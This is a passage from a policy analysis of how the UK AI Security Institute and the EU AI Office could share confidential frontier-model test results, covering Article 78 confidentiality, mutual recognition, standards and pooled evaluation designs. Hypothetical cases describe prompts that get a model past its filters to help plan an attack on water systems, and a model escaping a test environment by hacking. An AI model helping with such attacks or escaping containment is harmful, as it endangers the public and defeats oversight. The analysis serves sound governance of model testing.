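One proposal was for the two bodies to sign a memorandum of understanding, as a first step towards results that both could use. Neither has announced one. AISI has signed such a memorandum with Australia's institute, which was still getting started, so the format is not an obstacle. The Digital Partnership is an obvious place for an EU version, though the two bodies could also sign one without waiting for it.

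Another proposal, for joint testing once the AI Office had set up its technical unit, has been partly carried out. In March 2025 the Office had not yet done any technical evaluations. A few months later it ran hacking tests with AISI and Australia in the Network's exercise on AI agents. Because the models were open, the institutes needed no developer's consent and had few secrets to protect. AISI and the AI Office have not announced a joint test of an unreleased model, which would be much harder to arrange.

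The brief's conditions for working together have also become harder to meet. It recommends coordination where information is not very sensitive and the risks to cybersecurity and national security are low. It also identifies AISI's tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as potentially important to the AI Office. Those tests are among the most sensitive AISI has, and since Mythos many hacking tests are too. If the two bodies followed the brief strictly, they would work separately on much of what the AI Office most needs.

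The authors suggest AISI and the AI Office could still align the less sensitive parts of such tests. For example, in a test of biological knowledge, AISI could explain how it chose its expert graders, how many attempts it allowed and what score it considered worrying, while keeping the questions secret. The AI Office could then write its own questions and get a result that was at least roughly comparable.

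### Article 78 and authorities outside the EU

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to keep the information they obtain confidential. The rule protects trade secrets, source code, investigations, security interests and classified information. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, and must store it securely and delete it when they no longer need it.

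Under the article, the Commission and the member states may also share confidential information with "regulatory authorities of third countries", meaning countries outside the EU, where necessary and in line with any relevant international and trade agreements. They must first have agreed a confidentiality arrangement with the country concerned, and it must guarantee adequate protection.

AISI isn't a regulatory authority, so a literal reading of Article 78 would not let the Commission send it a developer's secrets, even under a perfect confidentiality arrangement. A court might accept a broader reading that included government bodies doing the technical work on which regulation depends, but the AI Office would take a risk by assuming so. Naming AISI as a partner in the Digital Partnership wouldn't solve this, because a political agreement doesn't change the Act. The EU could amend Article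 78, or the UK could give AISI regulatory powers, though AISI might then lose developers' trust.

The restriction applies only to confidential information, so the AI Office can send AISI its test methods, general conclusions and anything already public. The Office can presumably also share a developer's secrets if the developer consents. The condition on foreign authorities mainly limits what the EU sends out, while British law and AISI's promises to others mostly determine what AISI may send to the EU.

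### AISI's agreements with developers and classified findings

The detailed terms on which developers give AISI access to unreleased models are mostly not public, so outsiders can't tell whether AISI could ever show a report to the AI Office without first asking the developer. Developers will normally want to control who learns about an unreleased model's weaknesses. Even if an agreement didn't cover sharing with foreign authorities, AISI would have a strong reason to ask, because the developer could withhold its next model.

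AISI can share its own test tasks, software and grading criteria with the AI Office more freely, because they reveal nothing about a particular developer. It still has to trust the Office not to leak them.

Findings that the British government has classified fall under a separate agreement on protecting each other's classified information, which the EU and the UK concluded alongside their 2020 trade deal. The agreement covers the Commission. The recipient must protect the material to the same standard as its own, restrict it to people who need it, and get the sender's written consent before passing it on. Neither side is obliged to share anything. If a British document contains American intelligence, the UK would normally have to ask the US before showing it to the EU.

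Some European institutes may not yet be able to receive classified material. Bitkom's *AI Security Institute* (2026), a position paper by the German digital industry association, calls for a law that would allow the German institute to receive it. Until then, BSI may be a better recipient of classified British findings than the institute.

### One confidential report

A hypothetical case shows how these rules combine. In February 2027, an American developer gives AISI temporary access to a new model. AISI finds a short series of prompts that makes the model help plan an attack on a water company's control systems. It writes a 40-page report with the prompts and transcripts, plus a secret annex in which British intelligence assesses which water companies are most exposed. The developer adds a filter and releases the model in the EU in March. AISI suspects that the filter is easy to bypass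 and wants the AI Office to know.

Before the AI Office could read the report, four things would have to be in place:

1. The developer would have to consent, unless its agreement with AISI already allowed such sharing.
2. The British government would have to approve the transfer and decide what to do with the secret annex. It would probably leave the annex out, since the AI Office can test the filter without knowing which British water companies are vulnerable.
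3. AISI and the AI Office would need written terms on who may read the report, and whether the Office may use it as evidence or only as a reason to start looking.
4. The Office would need secure storage and a short list of readers, because the report contains working instructions for an attack.

The Office might then want to ask AISI whether the weakness is the same one the developer described in its reply to an information request. Asking would reveal part of a confidential reply, so Article 78 would apply. The Office would have to get the developer's permission or keep its question vague. A one-way transfer of results is therefore easier to arrange than a discussion, although two teams of testers usually need to talk to understand each other's results.

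After reading the report, the Office would still need its own evaluation before it could order the developer to fix the filter, but it would know what to test. Suppose its testers try the prompts 50 times on the version sold in the EU and get dangerous help 30 times. The Office could then demand better safeguards based on its own evidence from that version rather than on AISI's scores.

Using AISI's report only as a lead would fit an older principle of EU law. In a 1992 case about Spanish banks, the EU's Court of Justice held that national competition authorities could not use certain confidential information from the Commission as evidence in their own proceedings, but could consider it when deciding whether to open a case. That case concerned authorities inside the EU and a different law, so it is only a guide to how a court would treat AISI's report.

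The developer's right to defend itself would cause less trouble here than usual, because the developer has probably already seen AISI's report. AISI tests models partly so that developers can fix them. The greater risk to AISI is that the developer's lawyers ask for the private tasks AISI used to find the weakness. The AI Office could reduce that risk by basing its case entirely on its own 50 attempts.

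The Office probably can't demand access to the model before it is released, so in February it could only prepare. But if it received the report then, its testers could be ready on the day of the European release. If the consents took until June, people in the EU would have used a model with a known weakness for three months.

If AISI could not get the developer's consent, it could send a warning without names, for example that filters of a certain type fail against a certain kind of prompt. The AI Office could then question every provider that uses such filters, or buy ordinary access to their models and try that kind of prompt on them.

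### Whether companies would share less with AISI

A developer that gives AISI access to a model gets free expert testing and a chance to fix problems before customers find them. If the results might also go to an authority that can fine the developer, it may decide the testing is no longer worth the risk. It could refuse access, offer it later, or switch off fewer of the model's safeguards for testing. The UK would then lose information without the EU gaining any.

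This worry has influenced the design of Germany's new institute. Industry associations asked for a clear separation from regulators, and BSI has confirmed that the institute will not do regulatory work. Pralle and colleagues attribute AISI's success partly to having a scientific mandate separate from regulation. To address the worry, they propose that the German institute share only general findings that don't identify a developer with the Federal Network Agency and BSI.

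That would protect developers fairly well, though so few companies make the most advanced models that a regulator could sometimes guess which company a finding was about. It would also leave out the most useful details. The AI Office could use a general warning about weak filters to decide what to test, but it wouldn't learn from the warning that a particular model on sale in Europe will help attack a water company.

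Another reply is that developers already face this risk, because the AI Office can get outside testers' reports from them under the Act or the Code of Practice. A signatory that avoided AISI would still generally be expected to have outside testing under the Code. This only partly answers the objection, because a developer could choose a private evaluator that it pays, or rely on the Code's exception for existing confidentiality commitments. A developer may also be more comfortable sending a report itself, with its own explanation, than learning that AISI has sent it.

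AISI could instead share only its methods. If it gave the AI Office its tasks and trained some of the Office's staff to run them, the Office could test released models under its own powers, and AISI would not pass on any developer's secrets. Developers would have little reason to treat AISI differently, since the EU's findings would come from the EU's own tests. But the Office would have to repeat the work with a much smaller team.

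Sharing results with the developer's consent avoids the objection, and some developers might agree if it saved them a second round of tests. But if developers decide after seeing the results, the AI Office may receive only the good ones. For example, if AISI tests ten models and finds serious weaknesses in three, the Office may receive only the other seven reports. If developers have to decide before testing starts, the Office will at least see both good and bad results from those that agree.

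AISI isn't known to have passed a confidential result to the AI Office, so there is no public evidence of how developers would react. AISI's loss of early access in September 2026 is weak evidence for the objection, because the pressure came from the White House, not from fear of European fines. AISI and the AI Office could find out with little effort by asking one willing developer to agree, before a test begins, that both may read the report.

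## Legal recognition of tests carried out in another country

If AISI and a developer both agreed to share a report with the AI Office, the Office would still have to decide how much legal weight to give it, which depends on whether the report concerns a product or a general-purpose model. Some high-risk products need a certificate from an approved assessor before sale, and the EU can agree by treaty to accept certificates from another country. A general-purpose model needs no certificate, so such a treaty would not apply to it. The AI Office can treat a foreign test of a model only as evidence, to be weighed along with everything else it knows.

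### Which AI products need a certificate

A provider must show that a high-risk system meets the AI Act's requirements before selling it. The Act calls this a conformity assessment. Like the French company in the earlier example, a British company could assess its own hiring tool. It could then sell the tool in Spain without a treaty, as long as it had a legal representative in the EU.

Outside assessment applies mainly to two kinds of product. The first is biometric systems, such as facial recognition, whose providers can avoid it only by fully applying official European standards, most of which do not exist yet. The second is products that already need an outside assessment under EU safety law, including many medical devices, where the same assessment also covers the AI. A British maker of software that analyses X-rays may therefore need a certificate from a notified body in the EU.

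### Assessors outside the EU

Article 39 of the EU AI Act allows an assessor from another country to do the work of a notified body if the EU has an agreement with that country. The assessor must also meet the Act's requirements for notified bodies, which cover matters such as independence and competence, or ensure "an equivalent level of compliance". Assessors that meet these conditions "may be authorised", but the article does not require it.

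Under Recital 127 in the AI Act's preamble, the European Commission should "actively explore" ways of recognising foreign assessments and, in particular, pursue mutual recognition agreements.

The UK would not need its own AI Act to sign an agreement with the EU on recognising each other's tests. Such agreements usually let a laboratory in one country test products against the other country's rules. The UK government's *UK Swiss Agreement Conformity Assessment* (2022) states that neither side has to accept the other's standards or technical regulations. Under a similar deal with the EU, a laboratory in Manchester could test a facial recognition system against the EU's AI Act and issue a certificate valid in all 27 member states.

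A deal on AI alone would bring European laboratories little new business, because British law doesn't require certificates for AI systems as such. To give the EU enough in return, the deal would probably have to cover other sectors too, such as machinery and electronics.

British assessors can already get round the problem by opening a subsidiary in the EU and having it approved there. The British Standards Institution, which certifies products as well as writing standards, did this in Amsterdam before Brexit. AISI would gain nothing from Article 39, because it tests models and doesn't certify products.

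### What the trade agreement says about testing

The EU-UK Trade and Cooperation Agreement of December 2020 does not oblige either side to accept conformity certificates from the other's assessors. In the text published by the Council of the European Union, Article 93 requires each side to choose assessment procedures that are proportionate to the risk and to consider a manufacturer's own declaration as one possible proof that a product complies. It also requires each side to encourage its assessors to join international arrangements for accepting results.

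The EU-UK trade agreement requires each side to let its assessors subcontract testing to laboratories in the other's territory. A notified body in Germany could send a facial recognition system to a British laboratory, study the results and issue the certificate itself. However, the AI Act may not allow this, because it says that subcontractors must meet the same requirements as notified bodies, which include being established under the law of a member state. A strict reading would exclude the British laboratory, but would also make the trade agreement's requirement almost meaningless.

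Under Article 96, market surveillance authorities may exchange officials and information on enforcement, risk assessment methods and product testing. They must keep the information confidential and use it only to protect consumers, health, safety or the environment. If a British inspector found that an AI-powered toy encouraged children to play with matches, the UK could share the test results with an EU authority. A finding that a hiring tool discriminates against older women would be harder to share, because job applicants aren't consumers and equality isn't one of the permitted purposes. The chapter covers only trade in goods, so it probably doesn't apply to models and tools that customers use over the internet.

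In the 2020 negotiations, the UK asked for mutual recognition of conformity assessment and pointed out that the EU had agreed to something similar with Canada. The EU refused. Its chief negotiator, Michel Barnier, questioned whether it was in the EU's interest for Britain to remain a certification centre for the European market after leaving it.

British organisations still promote the idea. The UK Domestic Advisory Group, through which businesses, unions and others advise the government on the trade agreement, lists a "shared and mutual understanding" of the idea's benefits among the long-term priorities in its *Priorities Report*. The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a think tank, estimates in *UK exports to EU could have been £6.5 billion a year higher* that doing without it cost the UK between £3.7 billion and £6.5 billion a year in exports from 2021 to 2024, with cars, electronics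 and pharmaceuticals affected most. IPPR wants a deal in which the UK would follow EU product rules as they change.

Neither the UK nor the EU made recognising each other's conformity assessments a priority in 2026. The British government's October reply to MPs, in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *UK-EU relations a decade on* (2026), lists the areas in which it had agreed to negotiate, including food, emissions, energy and youth mobility, but not conformity assessment. A Commission spokesman named only food, emissions trading and youth mobility as the current strands of negotiation, according to Anadolu Agency's *EU says UK remains close partner amid ongoing technical talks*. In a joint statement from the Council of the European Union, leaders at the November summit said that the trade agreement "functions effectively", though certain barriers needed more work.

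Britain also has little to bargain with. It still accepts many goods that carry the EU's CE mark, so European manufacturers already have much of what a recognition agreement would give them.

### Using an AISI test as evidence against a developer

The AI Office needs no treaty to consider a British test of a general-purpose model, but it must be able to defend any resulting decision in court. Suppose a developer reports to the Office that its model's filters block 98% of requests for help with cyberattacks. AISI makes 200 such requests and gets help with 40, a failure rate of 20% instead of 2%. The developer and AISI let the Office use the result, and the Office considers a fine for inadequate risk assessment.

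The Office would first have to show that AISI tested the version sold in the EU, with the same filters, and that the result is relevant to something the law requires. A fine requires a breach of duty, which a weak filter doesn't prove by itself. The gap between 2% and 20% is more useful, because it suggests that the developer's own testing was poor.

The developer will probably reply that its figure came from ordinary requests, while AISI's experts used clever ways round the filter, so both figures could be correct. But Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to carry out adversarial testing using methods that reflect "the state of the art". This means attacking their own model as a determined opponent would. AISI's published methods could help the Office show what the state of the art was, even if it used none of AISI's results.

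EU law has few fixed rules about which evidence the Commission may use. In *Dalmine*, a 2007 judgment about a cartel of steel tube makers, the EU's Court of Justice allowed the Commission to rely on statements that Italian prosecutors had collected for their own investigation. The Court said that the only criterion for judging evidence is its reliability. To assess reliability, judges look at who produced a document, for whom and in what circumstances.

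AISI would do fairly well by that measure. Its staff are experts, it doesn't compete with the developer, and it would have written its report before any legal dispute began. The Office would still need the settings and transcripts to show how AISI got its result. It would also want AISI to answer questions later, but an EU court probably could not compel a British official to do so.

The AI Office would need staff or advisers who understood AISI's test well enough to judge it for themselves, rather than rely on AISI's reputation. This follows from a 1991 case in which the Court of Justice declared a Commission decision invalid. The Commission had refused to let a Munich university import a Japanese electron microscope free of duty, because a group of experts advised that European microscopes were just as good. The Court found that the group lacked members with the necessary knowledge of the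 university's research fields, and that the university had had no chance to put its case.

The developer must be able to reply to the evidence. If AISI let the Office read the report but not show it to the developer's side, the Office could use it to guide its investigation but not as proof. In *AEG*, a 1983 competition case, the Court of Justice disregarded documents that the company had not been able to comment on. A developer that sees the 200 requests can run them again, or pay another laboratory to do so, and the Office must seriously consider any different result.

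The developer has two months to challenge a Commission decision before the EU's General Court. Judges allow the Commission some discretion on complex technical questions, but since the *Tetra Laval* merger case of 2005 they have checked whether the evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete enough to support the conclusion. They can also replace the Commission's fine with an amount of their own.

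They would probably also ask why the Office had relied on someone else's test when it has the power to test the model itself. Running a small test of its own would be a good answer. In 50 requests, a quarter as many as AISI made, the model should help about ten times if AISI's figure is right and about once if the developer's is.

The Office could rely more heavily on AISI in an emergency. In 2002, an EU court upheld an EU ban on an antibiotic in animal feed, which the drug company Pfizer had challenged. Denmark had banned the antibiotic first and supplied new evidence of a risk to human health, but the EU's scientific committee did not think the evidence justified a ban. The court ruled that the EU could act before the science was settled, as long as the risk was more than hypothetical and the EU gave good scientific reasons for departing from the committee's advice. Similar reasoning might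 support an interim order based on an AISI test while the Office ran its own.

### Standards and accreditation

Technical standards can make a foreign test easier to use because both sides know in advance what to measure and how. Under the AI Act, a provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, as a commentary on *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* explains. A standard is harmonised if European standards bodies wrote it at the Commission's request and the EU has published a reference to it.

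JTC 21 is the AI committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC. In 2023 the Commission asked it to write standards by April 2025 on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, accuracy and human oversight. The committee missed that deadline by a wide margin.

The delay in standards affects recognition across borders as well as companies' plans. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for example. Without a standard, assessors in Lyon and Manchester could reasonably disagree about what is appropriate for a face scanner at a stadium. The EU would have to trust the Manchester assessor's judgement as well as its measurements. The missing standards also increase the need for assessors, because without them providers of biometric systems cannot avoid outside assessment.

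The British Standards Institution remained a member of CEN and CENELEC after Brexit, so its experts can still help to write JTC 21's standards. It must also adopt finished European standards as British ones and withdraw any British standards that conflict with them. British laboratories will therefore be able to work from the same text as French ones, even though no British law requires them to. The UK has less influence over the outcome, because a 2022 EU law allows only national bodies within the single market to make the main decisions on standards that the Commission requests.

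Those rules may change again. In EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), a small-business lobby complains that a proposed law would limit small companies' role in standard-setting to supporting EU legislation.

The standards requested in 2023 concern high-risk systems, so even the full set would not cover how AISI or the AI Office should test whether a model can attack a computer network. International standards might eventually help with such tests. The trade agreement requires both sides to base technical regulations on relevant international standards unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate, and it lists the standards organisations ISO and IEC as sources. Both have published standards on AI, but many of these deal with how an organisation manages its own risks, whereas the AI Act is mainly about risks to other people.

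Another ISO and IEC standard, ISO/IEC 17025, sets requirements for laboratories' competence, impartiality, record-keeping and valid methods. An accreditation body visits a laboratory, checks its work against the standard and accredits it for particular kinds of test. In the UK, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) does this. UKAS takes part in a worldwide arrangement in which accreditation bodies recognise each other's accreditations, but since Brexit it has not counted as a national accreditation body under EU law. UKAS accreditation can help persuade an EU authority that a laboratory is competent, but it cannot make the laboratory a notified body.

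Accreditors need to check different things depending on the assessor's task. Someone who reviews a company's quality management needs different skills from someone who tests a face scanner on thousands of photographs. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) examines how the choice of procedure affects the requirements for assessors.

Accreditation suits tests that stay the same for years, such as measuring how quickly a material burns. Tests of advanced models go out of date in months, and accreditors might need longer than that to approve one. They could instead examine laboratory practices that change slowly, such as how a laboratory stores transcripts, checks its graders and reports uncertainty. If AISI had this accreditation, the AI Office could more easily defend AISI's evidence in court, but it would still have to argue that the test measured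 the right thing.

### Medicines and food

The UK and the EU have agreed to accept some of each other's checks in two other fields, on very different terms.

| | Medicine factories | Food and plant health |
|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 2021 | Draft text published in November 2026, planned for 2028 |
| Rules | Each side keeps its own | The UK follows EU rules as they change |
| Benefit | Authorities accept each other's factory inspections | Most goods cross the border without health certificates or routine checks |
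| If one side has doubts or falls behind | It may reject a document, inspect for itself or suspend recognition | The EU may take temporary measures if the UK does not adopt a new rule |
| Disputes | No formal dispute settlement | Arbitration, with the EU's Court of Justice interpreting EU law |

The medicines arrangement, *Annex 12 Medicinal Products* of the trade agreement, covers medicines for people and animals, their active ingredients and products still in clinical trials. Each side must recognise the other's inspections that check whether a factory follows good manufacturing practice, the rules that ensure a consistent and safe product. It must also accept the resulting reports and certificates. When one authority asks for such a document, the other should try to send it within 30 days.

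The annex does not cover batch tests, the laboratory checks on each batch of medicine a factory produces. According to *The case for agreeing medicine quality checks between the UK and EU*, a page from the British pharmaceutical industry's trade association (ABPI), companies must retest medicines exported from the UK when they enter the EU. Retesting can delay the medicines by six weeks on average and cost up to £5,200 per analysis. The UK accepts EU batch tests without asking for the same in return. Both sides have agreements on batch testing with the same seven countries, including the US and Japan, so the obstacle doesn't seem to be technical.

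An AISI evaluation applies to one version of one model, so it is more like a batch test than a factory inspection. The closest equivalent to a factory inspection would be an audit of how a developer tests its models and protects their weights. Those practices change more slowly than the models, so an audit would stay useful for longer and may be the better candidate for legal recognition.

Several of the annex's safeguards would suit AI. An authority that rejects a document must give its reasons and may ask the other side for clarification. An authority can also inspect a factory itself after giving written notice, and the other authority may send someone along. Each side must give 60 days' notice before changing its rules on manufacturing practice, so that the other can decide whether it still trusts the inspections. If the AI Office and AISI worked this way, the Office could still decide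 for itself, and AISI would learn which of its methods the Office found unconvincing. But they would need shorter deadlines, because a developer can replace a model within two months.

The EU's agreement with the US shows how regulators can build that trust. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has let its members rely on American inspections only since November 2017. According to EMA's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026), the EU first confirmed that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had the "capability, capacity and procedures" to carry out these inspections. The AI Office could likewise examine AISI thoroughly once, instead of starting again with every report.

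Location would be a bigger problem, because the duty in the medicines annex applies only to factories in the inspecting authority's own territory. Each side may also accept the other's inspections elsewhere, on its own terms. If an AI agreement copied that rule, the AI Office would have to accept British findings about Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, but not about OpenAI or Anthropic. The EU has relaxed this limit for the US. Taylor (2025), in *Euro Roundup*, reported that EMA began accepting FDA findings about factories outside the US in 2025, after a pilot programme. EMA had begun accepting FDA findings about American factories eight years earlier.

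The medicines arrangement depends on two things that are missing in AI. British and EU medicines inspectors work from very similar rules, because the UK kept most of the EU's rules when it left and both draw on international guidelines. They can also inspect factories without the owner's consent, a power that AISI does not have over AI developers.

Politics can interfere even with a technical arrangement. In October 2022, the UK wanted to set up the joint working groups provided for in the trade agreement, including the one on medicines. The EU replied that it first wanted the UK to meet its obligations under all their agreements, according to the UK government's *Minutes of the second Trade Specialised Committee on Technical Barriers to Trade*. The medicines group was meeting by April 2024, when it agreed on its rules of procedure (UK government, *Working Group on Medicinal Products meeting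 minutes*). The duty to recognise inspections didn't depend on the group, because it is in the annex itself. An agreement on AI would be safer if it also put the duty of recognition in its own text and left as little as possible to later committees.

The food agreement gives the UK much more but leaves it much less independent. Exporters will no longer need health certificates costing up to €239 per shipment, according to The Brussels Times' *EU-UK trade agreement welcomed by European retail group* (2026), though not before March 2028, according to Harvey's *UK-EU SPS agreement* (2026). In exchange, the UK must apply the same rules as the EU "at all times" in the areas covered, according to the draft in the European Commission's *Agreement between the European Union and the United Kingdom*.

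*UK–EU SPS and ETS agreements* (Fella, 2026), a briefing for the British Parliament, describes the terms of the food agreement. The UK will be able to comment on new EU food rules at an early stage but not vote on them. If an arbitration tribunal finds that one side has broken the agreement and that side doesn't comply, the other may suspend parts of the food agreement or of the main trade agreement. A side that withdraws within the first ten years must normally pay the other's costs of rebuilding border checks.

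That bargain would be hard to copy for AI. The UK would have to pass a law resembling the AI Act and keep changing it to match, just after the EU had postponed large parts of the Act. The reward would also be smaller, because models reach European customers over the internet and there is no border check to remove, as there is for British cheese. Most of the savings from fewer repeated tests would go to American developers.

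Some of the food agreement's smaller features would be easier to adopt. The UK will pay towards the EU agencies and information systems it takes part in. It could also pay to join a shared database of AI incidents or a testing programme without adopting EU law in full. The agreement's early consultation on new rules would also work for AI. The AI Board can already invite outside experts to its meetings case by case, so AISI's staff could comment on a planned EU testing method before the AI Office began to use it.

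## Proposals for pooling evaluation in Europe

Sharing results is more useful when both sides have some to share, and the EU still runs few tests of advanced models itself. Politicians, officials and researchers have suggested five main ways to change that: a larger testing unit inside the AI Office, a separate European evaluator, a network of national institutes, a permanent programme with the UK, and an international body. The Commission plans to support the separate evaluator from 2027. Most of the other ideas still exist only as short passages in speeches, letters and declarations.

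### A larger testing unit inside the AI Office

The think tank CEPS argued in June 2026 that the EU has most of the law it needs but lacks the means to apply it. CEPS wants "an AI Office that can evaluate offensive cyber capabilities in-house", so that the Office does not have to trust developers' reports about themselves. It pointed to the weeks ENISA had spent asking Anthropic for access to Mythos.

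In the open letter they sent to EU leaders in November, non-profit organisations and researchers made a similar request. According to Uuk, the letter's examples of claims the EU should be able to check were evaluation results and the amount of computing power a developer had used. Checking these takes different skills, because testers can rerun an evaluation but need records of the hardware and the training run to verify computing power. Computing power matters because the AI Act presumes that a model belongs in the systemic-risk category if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

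A larger safety unit in the AI Office could use the Office's existing right of access to models on the EU market and pass findings directly to the colleagues who enforce the law. Expanding it would also be fairly cheap. Germany's estimate for its Federal Network Agency comes to about €144,000 per post per year, including overheads. At that rate, expanding the unit from just over 40 people, the figure Agence Europe gives, to 100 would cost less than €9 million a year, plus the cost of computing. Recruiting 60 suitable people who will accept the Commission's pay and wait through its hiring procedure is likely to be harder than funding the posts.

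The unit's main weakness is timing. The Office probably cannot demand a model before release, when a developer can most easily fix a fault.

### A separate European evaluator

The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 7 July, notes that most leading third-party organisations that test models before release are based outside the EU. The Commission therefore intends to invite bids to set up an "EU evaluation capacity" in 2027. This body would test what models can do and how well their safeguards work. It must cover cybersecurity and could cover other risks, such as the misuse of biology.

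The word "capacity" leaves the form open, so the winning bid could come from a new institute or from a group of universities and companies. The evaluator would have no power to certify or ban a model. Developers that have signed the Code of Practice generally need outside tests, and the Commission wants to give them a European option. They could still choose AISI or a private company, so the new evaluator would have to attract them with good work.

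The evaluator would have separate staff and powers from the Office, but developers could not expect it to keep its findings from the Office. The Commission is counting on the Code's rule that signatories normally pass on outside evaluators' reports.

The Commission might also want to appoint the evaluator as an independent expert when it uses its own power to examine a model. But the Commission must consider an expert's recent contracts with model providers. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google became clients of the evaluator, the Commission might hesitate to appoint it in a case against any of them. Paying the evaluator from public funds would reduce the problem, though its access agreements with developers might still count as contracts.

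On 16 November, the Commission's scientific advisers and its ethics group called for Europe to expand its ability to evaluate AI independently of the companies and non-European actors that develop it. Their joint statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, supports better evaluation infrastructure in general terms, so it is compatible with either a separate evaluator or a larger AI Office.

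### National institutes that divide the work

In a speech at the RAID Conference, Virkkunen called for closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations, Uuk reported on 6 October. She also promised to keep seeking an international agreement on AI security despite American resistance. Uuk's summary mentions no shared budget or division of subjects between countries.

The follow-up was mainly diplomatic. By late November, Virkkunen was pursuing international rules through the G7, the G20 and the UN. EU officials hoped that Republican losses in the US midterm elections would make an agreement more likely, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. The Commission has not announced a programme in which national institutes divide tests among themselves.

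The idea of a network is older than her speech. Pralle and colleagues trace Germany's new institute to a 2024 statement in Seoul, in which governments promised to support such institutes and build networks between them. Grimm, in *Getting frontier access*, sees national institutes as one of the shortest routes for European governments to start using the most advanced AI. These institutes deal directly with the developers and, ideally, employ people who understand the technology. He recommends AISI as the model to learn from.

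None of these supporters has published a plan for dividing the work by risk area. In one possible division, Germany would test for cyberattacks, France for loss of control, the Netherlands for biological weapons and Spain for harmful manipulation, so each country would need only one team of specialists. An institute in Paris could also hire people who do not want to move to Brussels, and pay them under French rules.

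The subjects overlap, though. A model that escapes from a test environment usually does so by hacking, so the French testers would need the German transcripts. If German officials had classified them on national security grounds, the French might not get them. And if only one institute tested for biological weapons, no other team could notice its mistakes.

The developer would also have to trust four organisations with an unreleased model. If each independently had a 2% chance of a serious leak in a given year, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 8%. One remedy would be to keep the model on a single secure system and let the four teams connect to it.

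The institutes would have no right of access of their own, but once a model was on the market, the Commission could appoint their staff as experts in one of its evaluations. German specialists could then run the hacking tests under EU powers if they met the conditions on independence and confidentiality.

### A standing programme with the UK

In her annual speech to the European Parliament on 16 September, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen promised closer safety cooperation with Canada, the UK and other like-minded countries, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). She also called for countries to test and evaluate the most advanced models together, according to The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026).

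The July action plan commits the AI Office to taking part in the evaluation network that AISI coordinates, according to the cybersecurity news site The Record. The Office was already taking part, so the commitment adds little. The Oxford brief by Thurnherr and colleagues is still the closest there is to a design for a more permanent arrangement.

In a standing programme, AISI could test a model before release, with the developer's consent, and the AI Office could run the same tasks on the version sold in the EU. Suppose AISI gets dangerous help from the model in 60 of 100 attempts. If the Office later gets it in five of 100, the developer's fixes have probably worked. If the Office gets it in 55, they probably haven't, and the Office has its own evidence from the product on sale.

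This would require AISI to give the Office its tasks and the developer to let the Office see the earlier result. The programme would also need a budget that lasted longer than one exercise. Having each side pay its own staff would be simple, but either could then leave when money ran short.

### An international body

Finland and Norway launched their proposal on 21 September 2026. The text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), makes three requests:

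- Companies should adopt safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, with enough access for qualified evaluators to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give all regions access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should "explore creating an international institution" to set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

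Leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries signed at the launch, along with von der Leyen. Besides Finland and Norway, the countries were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. A day later the number had risen to 21, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). By early November about 30 countries had signed, and Norway was pressing the EU for concrete results, according to Teraz.sk's *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026).

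The US, China, the UK and France did not sign at the launch. The US and China matter most because their companies make nearly all of the leading models. The US government opposes international regulation, arguing that it would hold back innovation, and Trump has called the existential risks of AI a "hoax", as Uuk reports.

The signatories have only asked UN members to explore creating a body to monitor AI safety, although press accounts describe this as a proposal to create one. The text does not specify whether the institution would test models itself or check tests done by others, or where its funding would come from.

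Capability thresholds also depend on comparable tests. Suppose states agreed to meet when a model could take over AISI's simulated company network in at least half of its attempts. Mythos Preview would have been below that threshold in April 2026, when it succeeded in three of ten attempts, and above it in May, when a newer version succeeded in six. A smaller token budget might have kept both versions below it. States would need to agree on the test settings and on who runs the test before they could use such a threshold.

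Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI. The November open letter asked the EU to support it, according to Uuk. Its name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators but cannot give them binding orders.

### What developers promised in Paris

Some developers signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They agreed to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", in line with "existing practices and arrangements".

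This is much weaker than the mandatory testing before release that Finland and Norway had asked for. The promise does not require evaluation before release, and it leaves developers much room to decide when testing is appropriate. OpenAI and Anthropic, which both signed, could probably keep it by continuing to work with the evaluators they already use. Google and Meta are not signatories.

Six countries signed on the day, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, lists nine, including the UK. The promise could therefore help AISI a little, because the British government can remind developers of it when they hesitate to provide a model. The AI Office can already demand more from developers whose models are on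 the EU market.

### How the designs compare

| Design | Who obtains access | Who pays and hires | Who may see confidential results | Who can act on them | If a developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger AI Office unit | The Office, by law, for models on the EU market | The Commission, from the EU budget | The Office and, in a case, the developer's side | The AI Office | The Office can fine it |
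| Separate evaluator | The evaluator, with consent | The evaluator hires; the EU probably pays at first | The evaluator, the developer and usually the AI Office | The AI Office | It can choose another tester |
| National institutes | Each institute, with consent | Member states | The institute that ran the test; others by agreement | The AI Office; governments can strengthen their own defences | Only the AI Office can insist, after release |
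| Programme with the UK | AISI with consent; the AI Office by law | Each side pays its own staff | Depends on consent and on both sides' secrecy rules | The AI Office | AISI has to accept it; the Office can insist after release |
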